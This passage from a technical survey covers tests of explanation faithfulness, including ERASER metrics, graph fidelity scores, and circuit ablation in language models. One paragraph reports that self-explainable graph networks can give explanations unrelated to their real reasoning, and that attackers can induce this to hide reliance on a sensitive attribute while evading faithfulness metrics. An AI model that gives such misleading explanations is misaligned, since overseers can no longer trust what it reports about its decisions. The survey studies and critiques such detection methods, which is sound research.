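| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.149 | 0.178 | 0.179 | 0.163 | 0.160 |

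Adding gradients improved attention on every dataset and brought it close to SHAP. The combined method also needs only one forward and one backward pass, while SHAP needs many forward passes. Eggen and colleagues calculate Shapley values from the combined weights, but they point out that this only rescales the weights in this version, so the improvement over plain attention comes from the gradients.

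Eggen and colleagues mask words instead of deleting them and use cut-offs of 0, 10, 20 and 50%, so their scores are not directly comparable with ERASER's. Their formula also divides the sum of the four results by five, which makes comprehensiveness 40% lower than a plain average over the last three cut-offs.

The image method tests whether a general concept, such as stripes, affects the prediction of a class, such as zebra, and it does so without removing anything. Eggen and colleagues found a direction in the model's internal representations that separates 120 images of the concept from 120 images of other concepts. They measured the share of 200 zebra images for which a small move in that direction would raise the model's score for "zebra". They say the text method could also work on images, but they report no such results, so the study does not show how well attention explains image predictions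 under ERASER's metrics.

### Written explanations of images

Some models answer a question about a picture and then explain the answer in a sentence. In a master's thesis, *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, Ambsdorf (2022) adapted ERASER's metrics to test such explanations. In one example, a model says the people in a picture are playing tennis and explains, "They are holding tennis rackets". The explanation is convincing, but the model may have based its answer on the net and the court.

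Ambsdorf's method has three steps:

1. Use integrated gradients to find which image features and words most influenced the writing of the explanation.
2. Remove those features from the input of the part of the model that chooses the answer, or keep only those features.
3. Measure how far the probability of the original answer falls.

If the explanation and the answer depend on the same evidence, comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency low. Ambsdorf uses ERASER's five percentages and tests the image and the words separately. Image features are set to zero, and words are replaced with padding.

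The tests used e-UG, a model in which one module chooses the answer and another writes the explanation. The writing module receives the answering module's internal features, along with the question and answer as text. Ambsdorf expected explanations to be most faithful when the writing module received only the internal features, because it would have to use the information behind the answer. Ambsdorf expected the least faithful explanations when the module received only the text, because it could then generate a reason without access to the image.

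The results did not match these predictions. VQA-X contains questions about pictures, and e-SNLI-VE asks whether a picture supports a sentence.

| Dataset and metric | Original model | Internal features only | Question and answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-X, words: sufficiency | 0.221 | 0.200 | 0.129 |
| VQA-X, words: comprehensiveness | 0.608 | 0.547 | 0.600 |
| VQA-X, image: sufficiency | 0.237 | 0.266 | – |
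| VQA-X, image: comprehensiveness | 0.218 | 0.210 | – |
| e-SNLI-VE, words: sufficiency | 0.184 | 0.166 | 0.097 |
| e-SNLI-VE, words: comprehensiveness | 0.461 | 0.386 | 0.395 |
| e-SNLI-VE, image: sufficiency | 0.113 | 0.149 | – |
| e-SNLI-VE, image: comprehensiveness | 0.142 | 0.111 | – |

The version that was supposed to be least faithful scored better than the one that was supposed to be most faithful on all four word measures. The two metrics also had almost no correlation with Ambsdorf's third measure, which directly compares the attributions for the answer and the explanation. That measure improved as expected for the words in e-SNLI-VE, but not for the images or for VQA-X.

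It is hard to tell whether the predictions or the metrics were wrong. Ambsdorf trained each version separately, so comparing them has the usual problem of comparing raw scores across models. There is also no random baseline, and the method assumes that integrated gradients correctly identifies what influenced the explanation.

Even a perfect score would not show that the sentence is true, because the writing module could use exactly the same part of the picture as the answering module and still describe it wrongly. Ambsdorf accepts that using the same evidence is necessary for a faithful explanation but does not guarantee one.

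### Silencing spoken words

In *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features* (2023), Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues applied ERASER's metrics to models that classify recordings without first turning them into text. They matched each recording to a transcript to find when each word starts and ends. To remove a word, they silenced that stretch of audio by setting it to zero.

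The explanations come from silencing one word at a time. For the command "Turn up the bedroom heat", silencing "up" lowered the probability of the action "increase" by 0.545, and silencing "bedroom" lowered the probability of the location "bedroom" by 0.997.

They then silenced the top-ranked words together, or kept only those words, and compared the results with those from random rankings. The first three rows below come from a set of English commands, the fourth from Italian requests, and the last from acted English conversations.

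| Prediction | Comprehensiveness: word scores | Comprehensiveness: random | Sufficiency: word scores | Sufficiency: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.619 | 0.294 | 0.158 | 0.474 |
| Object | 0.623 | 0.246 | 0.083 | 0.444 |
| Location | 0.465 | 0.195 | 0.065 | 0.339 |
| Italian request | 0.693 | 0.324 | 0.164 | 0.557 |
| Emotion | 0.508 | 0.273 | 0.311 | 0.450 |

The explanations easily beat random rankings in every row, but they had a built-in advantage because both the explanation method and the metrics silence words. Their lead was smallest for emotion on both metrics, probably because emotion depends on tone of voice as well as particular words.

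A speaker's pitch can't be deleted from a recording the way a word can be deleted from text, because every voice has a pitch. Pastor and colleagues instead raise or lower the pitch, change the speed, or add echo or background noise, and average the effect on the prediction. This resembles comprehensiveness, but sufficiency has no obvious equivalent, since a recording can't keep its pitch and lose everything else.

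Of these changes, background noise had the largest effect on the English commands. On average, it lowered the probability of the predicted object by 0.69 and the predicted action by 0.59. Models this sensitive to background sound might also react to sudden silence, regardless of which word it replaced. Pastor and colleagues planned to study how the choice of alteration affects their results. Comparing silence with ordinary room noise would be a useful check.

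### Tables and measurements over time

Zero means silence in an audio recording, but it may mean frost in a temperature record or a stopped heart in a heart monitor's readings. Testing a model on such data requires a replacement that does not add evidence of its own.

For tables, researchers often replace a value with the column's average. This hides the importance of any feature that was already average. If a loan applicant has exactly the average income, replacing it changes nothing, even if the lender's model relies on income more than any other feature. Averages can also create unlikely people, such as a 19-year-old with 12 years in the same job. The reference applicant in Shanklin and colleagues' credit example avoids such unlikely combinations only if the reference values make sense when mixed with the applicant's own.

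Zhou and Shah's software can search for the explanation with the best combination of comprehensiveness and sufficiency for tables and images as well as text. For tables, they demonstrate it on a model that uses features such as age and family relationship to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For images, they group neighbouring pixels and explain why a classifier recognised a border collie. These demonstrations show that the method runs on such data, but they include no scores to measure how well it works.

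### Keeping or removing part of a graph

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by chemical bonds. A graph neural network updates each node using information from its neighbours, so after three rounds of updates a node can depend on others up to three steps away. An explanation is usually a subgraph containing the edges and node properties that mattered to the prediction.

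Graph researchers test such explanations with two fidelity scores:

fidelity plus = |p(full graph) − p(graph without the subgraph)|

fidelity minus = |p(full graph) − p(subgraph alone)|

Here p is the probability of the originally predicted class. A good explanation has high fidelity plus and low fidelity minus. The two scores closely resemble comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) traces them to separate work on graphs.

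Fidelity plus takes the absolute value of the change in probability, so it doesn't show whether removing a subgraph raised or lowered the probability. If removal raises the probability from 0.60 to 0.90, comprehensiveness is −0.30, which suggests that the subgraph was evidence against the prediction. Fidelity plus is 0.30, the same as if removal had lowered the probability from 0.60 to 0.30.

Fidelity plus also fails to penalise explanations that include irrelevant edges. Suppose a network's prediction for a node can use information only from its immediate neighbours, and the node is at one end of a long chain. A correct explanation contains only the edge to the node's neighbour, but an explanation containing the whole chain gets the same score, because removing either one cuts the node off from the rest of the graph.

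Some versions delete a random share of the subgraph instead of all of it, much as F-Fidelity does for other data. Azzolin and colleagues show that this doesn't solve the problem, because an important edge is equally likely to be deleted no matter how many useless edges surround it. They propose deleting a fixed number of edges, based on the average graph size in the dataset. If that number is one, an important edge has a 1 in 2 chance of being deleted from a two-edge explanation, but a 1 in 10 chance from a ten-edge explanation.

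They tested this by expanding one network's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%. The older score rose slightly, from 18 to 21 out of 100, while theirs fell from 54 to 34.

### Is faithfulness a sensible goal for graph networks?

Azzolin and colleagues also argue that perfect faithfulness is sometimes not worth aiming for. Under their strict definition, changing anything outside the explanation must never affect the output, and changing anything inside it must always do so.

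Some graph networks are injective, which means that they never give two different inputs the same internal representation. Any change within the network's reach therefore changes the representation. If such a network has three rounds of updates, a perfectly faithful explanation of one node's prediction would have to include everything within three steps of that node. A user could identify that region without looking at the prediction, so the explanation would be useless.

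This is a good argument against demanding perfect faithfulness, but a weaker one against measuring faithfulness by degree. A distant edge might change the probability by 0.001 and a nearby one by 0.50, so an explanation that includes only the nearby edge can still be useful. Azzolin and colleagues also argue that faithfulness is essential for networks meant to ignore features that vary between settings, because finding the right subgraph does not help if the rest of the graph still influences the prediction.

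Self-explainable graph networks work like select-then-predict models but pick a subgraph instead of words. This design does not ensure that their explanations are faithful, though strictly faithful explanations of these networks can be informative. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) found that faithfulness varied greatly between datasets, and that a comparison with uninformed explanations further weakened the claim that these networks are faithful by design.

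Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, identified a worse failure, in which self-explainable networks predict as accurately as possible while giving explanations unrelated to how they reached their predictions. This can happen by accident in ordinary training, or an attacker can cause it in order to hide a network's use of a sensitive attribute. Most existing faithfulness metrics can miss the problem, so a good score doesn't show that a network ignores that attribute. The paper introduces a metric that reliably detected these explanations in both cases.

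## Do the same tests work on parts inside a network?

Deleting a word can show that a prediction depends on it, but not how the network uses it. To study that, researchers use ablation: they keep the text the same, switch off a part of the network and measure the change in output. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats deleting words, removing training examples and ablating internal parts as one family of methods, because they all involve changing something and measuring the effect.

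The parts range from single neurons to whole circuits. A neuron is a single value that the network computes. An attention head is one of several units that work in parallel in a layer and copy information between tokens. A learned feature is a pattern across many neurons. Researchers usually find these with a sparse autoencoder, a second model that learns to rebuild the network's activations from a few patterns at a time. A circuit is a set of connected parts thought to carry out one behaviour, together with the connections between them.

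### Three tests of a circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues set out the usual tests in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They studied how GPT-2 small chooses between two names at the end of a sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

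They measured performance by the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". Below, M is the full model, C is the circuit, and F is the average logit difference. K is a set of parts from the circuit, and C ∖ K is the circuit with those parts switched off.

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small, so the circuit alone performs about as well as the full model.
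- **Completeness:** |F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)| is small for every K, so switching off the same parts does the same damage to the circuit and the model.
- **Minimality:** for every part v, there is some K without v for which |F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)| is large, so every part matters at least when certain others are off.

Suppose a network has two identical paths, A and B. Either path alone gives the full model's logit difference of 4, and with both switched off the difference is 0. A circuit containing only A is perfectly faithful. But switching off A reduces the circuit's logit difference to 0 while the full model's stays at 4, so the circuit is incomplete. A circuit with both paths passes all three tests, provided each path needs all its parts.

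The circuit that Wang and colleagues found had a logit difference within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, so it recovered 87% of the performance. Every part passed the minimality test, though some contributed as little as 1%. The circuit was weakest on completeness, where random choices of K revealed no serious gap but a search for the worst case found one of 3.09.

A simpler circuit that left out several heads had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, so it looked better than the full circuit, but even random choices of K showed that it was less complete. It lacked the backup heads, which take over the copying when the main name movers are off. Because of these backups, switching off all three main name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%.

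### How the tests compare with ERASER's

| Circuit test | What researchers switch off | Nearest ERASER metric |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Everything outside the circuit | Sufficiency |
| Completeness, as Wang and colleagues define it | The same parts in both the circuit and the full model | No single equivalent |
| Completeness, in a later and simpler version | The whole circuit | Comprehensiveness |
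| Minimality | One part, after switching off others | None |

In ERASER, "faithfulness" is the general property that both metrics are meant to measure, but in circuit research it usually means only that the circuit can reproduce the output. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) link the two meanings in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, they want explanations that reflect the model's reasoning, and they measure this by the similarity of outputs. But path A matches the output perfectly even though it is only half of the mechanism.

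The original completeness test includes something close to both ERASER metrics. If K is empty, the test is the same as the faithfulness test. If K is the whole circuit, it compares the model without the circuit to a model with everything switched off. There are too many sets in between to try them all, since even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore follows earlier research in removing the whole circuit and measuring how much the output changes.

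This simpler test can pass a circuit that is missing a necessary part. Suppose a later part works only when A and B are both active, which Chen and colleagues call an AND gate. Removing A is enough to stop it, so a circuit containing only A passes. That circuit fails the faithfulness test, because A does nothing alone. With an OR gate, where either A or B is enough, a circuit containing only A passes the faithfulness test but fails the removal test. A good circuit therefore has to pass both tests, just as a good rationale needs good scores on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

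A rationale also explains one prediction, whereas a circuit usually explains a task. The faithfulness formula compares the circuit's average performance over many sentences with the model's, so sentences where the circuit does better can cancel out those where it does worse.

### Did circuit research take its tests from ERASER?

The citations suggest that Wang and colleagues did not take their test from ERASER. They cite Jain and Wallace on misleading explanations, but not ERASER, which appeared three years before their paper. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) test whether learned features are sufficient and necessary for a task, and compare their test to Wang and colleagues' test. DeYoung and colleagues credit Zaidan and Yu for ERASER's metrics.

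There is no good evidence that one set of tests was based on the other, though a missing citation can't rule out indirect influence. Separate development would also fit complaints, reported by Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, that researchers in mechanistic interpretability often reinvent existing techniques. Circuit research is part of that field, which tries to reverse-engineer what networks compute.

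Some papers apply the terms comprehensiveness and sufficiency to parts inside a network. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) says that removing important heads should greatly reduce performance (comprehensiveness) and removing unimportant ones should hardly affect it (sufficiency). It also credits Jacovi and Goldberg with arguing that ablation satisfies the criteria for faithfulness. That overstates their position, since they describe the two metrics as a formal version of erasing inputs without endorsing the assumptions behind it. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) extends sufficiency to models that first predict human concepts and then use them to answer.

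The clearest use with results is in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhu and Luo, 2026). Zhu and Luo learned a shared set of features for three image models and trained a simple classifier on each model's representations. They then kept or removed the features that contributed most to the correct class, and divided the fall in that class's raw score by the size of the original score. Their metrics have the same names and basic formulas as ERASER's, but they credit Saliency-Bench, a 2025 benchmark for explanations of images.

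With only the top ten shared features, the classifier made the same prediction as with all of them 62–88% of the time. Without those ten, the predictions matched 26–48% of the time. Both tests measured the added classifier's predictions, not the image models' own outputs. Both also started from a reconstruction that captured about 60% of the variation in the original representations, so neither could detect reliance on the rest.

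### Twelve neurons and a spare route

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a language model whose parts are easier to interpret and trained it on short children's stories. Each of its five layers has 8,192 neurons in the block that follows attention, but at most eight of them can be active for any token, which pushes each neuron to specialise. Given a written description of a neuron, another language model predicted with 86.6% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a text, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

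They then looked for the neurons behind single predictions. For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. A beam search added neurons to the circuit one at a time, and the team calculated two ratios at each size:

F = probability with only the circuit's neurons / original probability

C = probability without the circuit's neurons / original probability

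A perfect circuit has an F of 1 and a C of 0. (C stands for completeness, although lower is better.) Both convert easily to ERASER's metrics:

sufficiency = original probability × (1 − F)

comprehensiveness = original probability × (1 − C)

They tested 16 prompts with a limit of 50 neurons. In 15 of them, a circuit recovered at least 95% of the original probability, and the median size of these circuits was 12 neurons. Here are four examples at the size where each first reached 95%:

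| Next word | Neurons | F | C | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eat | 11 | 0.956 | 0.198 | 0.043 | 0.788 |
| cry | 15 | 0.989 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.830 |
| read | 10 | 0.961 | 0.596 | 0.035 | 0.359 |
| mirror | 3 | 0.961 | 0.905 | 0.039 | 0.095 |

All four circuits have excellent sufficiency, but their comprehensiveness ranges from 0.830 to 0.095. For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons are enough to predict "mirror", yet removing them leaves 90.5% of that word's probability. Removing a 20-neuron circuit still leaves 62.5%. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that other pathways support the same word, much as a second insult in a review can support a negative prediction after someone deletes the first.

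The opposite also happens. For "cry", removing three neurons cut the probability by at least 80%, but the circuit needed 15 neurons to recover 95% of it. For "table", the numbers were four and 19. These look like AND gates, where a few neurons are necessary but far from enough.

The attention layers keep working in every test, so a circuit of 12 neurons is only a partial explanation. The search also chose neurons for their effect on the prediction, so a high F shows that a small sufficient circuit exists but doesn't show that it is the only one. For comparison, the team removed 11 random neurons, which left the probability of "eat" almost unchanged. If the team drew them from all 40,960 neurons, nearly all would already have been inactive. Removing random active neurons would be a fairer test.

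### Zeroing, averaging and swapping

The choice of deletion operator matters inside a network too. Researchers mainly use four kinds of ablation:

- **Zero:** set the part's output to zero.
- **Noise:** add random noise to the input's embeddings and use the activations that result.
- **Mean:** use the part's average output over a set of texts.
- **Resample:** swap in the part's output from a different text.

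Miller and colleagues warn that zeros and noise can push a model far outside its normal range, the same out-of-distribution problem as before. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts rely on a head's average output. Suppose a head's output is always between 4.8 and 5.2, depending on the name in the sentence, and a later part stops working if that output falls below 3. Zeroing the head stops the later part whatever the name is, while replacing the output with its average of 5 removes only the information about the name.

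Zeroing is less of a problem for a single neuron in the sparse model, since zero is its usual value. But the "mirror" test still creates a very unusual combination of activations, because it leaves at most three neurons active in the whole network, when up to eight are normally active in every layer for each token.

Using an average requires choosing which texts to average over. Wang and colleagues used sentences with three different names. This removed the information about which name was repeated but kept the grammar, so their circuit explains how GPT-2 chooses between the names, not how it predicts that a name should come next. Miller and colleagues conclude that the task a circuit must perform depends partly on the ablation. They found that seven earlier studies all used different methods, and that small changes in method often changed the scores considerably.

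Even two programs meant to zero a head can do different things. GPT-2 mixes the outputs of a layer's heads before passing them on. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared zeroing values after this mixing with zeroing one head before it. The results were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads had none in common. Only zeroing before the mixing isolates a head, so zeroing after it is a mistake, though an easy one to make.

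Some findings depend less on the ablation method. *Successor Heads* (2023) examined heads that help a model continue sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday". When it measured the heads' indirect effects, its results for four kinds of behaviour differed by at most about one percentage point between mean and resample ablation.

### When other parts take over

Networks can also react to ablation in a way that has no close equivalent in a text. A repeated insult is in the text before anything is removed, but a backup head may start copying names only after the main heads stop. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) studied such self-repair by substituting activations from 15 other prompts, so the effect is not just caused by zeroing. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, add that the amount of compensation varies between inputs. Because of self-repair,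 a removal test can make an important part look dispensable. Whether backup heads belong in the circuit is also debatable. They do if the circuit should predict what happens after damage, but perhaps not if it should describe only normal operation.

Swapping activations can mislead in the other direction. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment where a swap changed a model's answer through a route that was inactive before the swap, so the result did not show how the model normally reached its answer.

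Chen and colleagues propose combining two experiments to find redundant paths. The first runs the network on the normal text and replaces individual activations with ones from an altered text. The second runs it on the altered text and restores individual activations from the normal one.

| How A and B combine | Corrupting only A in the normal run | Restoring only A in the altered run |
|---|---|---|
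| Both needed (AND) | Output fails, so A is found | Nothing changes, so A is missed |
| Either enough (OR) | Nothing changes, so A is missed | Output recovers, so A is found |
| Effects add up (ADDER) | Output partly fails, so A is found | Output partly recovers, so A is found |

Connections that appear only in the first experiment belong to AND gates, those that appear only in the second belong to OR gates, and those that appear in both belong to ADDER gates. Combining the results gives a circuit that should pass both the faithfulness and removal tests. The sorting works only if both experiments are equally sensitive. If one is stricter, it can miss some ADDER connections, which are then mislabeled as AND or OR. Chen and colleagues introduced a score to detect this problem.

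Tests on learned features need another correction because the autoencoder never reconstructs an activation perfectly. Replacing the activation with an edited reconstruction changes the chosen feature but also discards everything the autoencoder missed. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the intended change to the original activation. This keeps the missed information, but the resulting activation may still be abnormal, so they also recommend using replacement values that occur naturally and comparing the edit with others of the same size.

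Controls like these can narrow a claim considerably. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* compared the heads it identified with random heads and with other heads from the same layers. Five heads had larger effects than both control groups on new examples, but the evidence that they were specific to the task was not robust.
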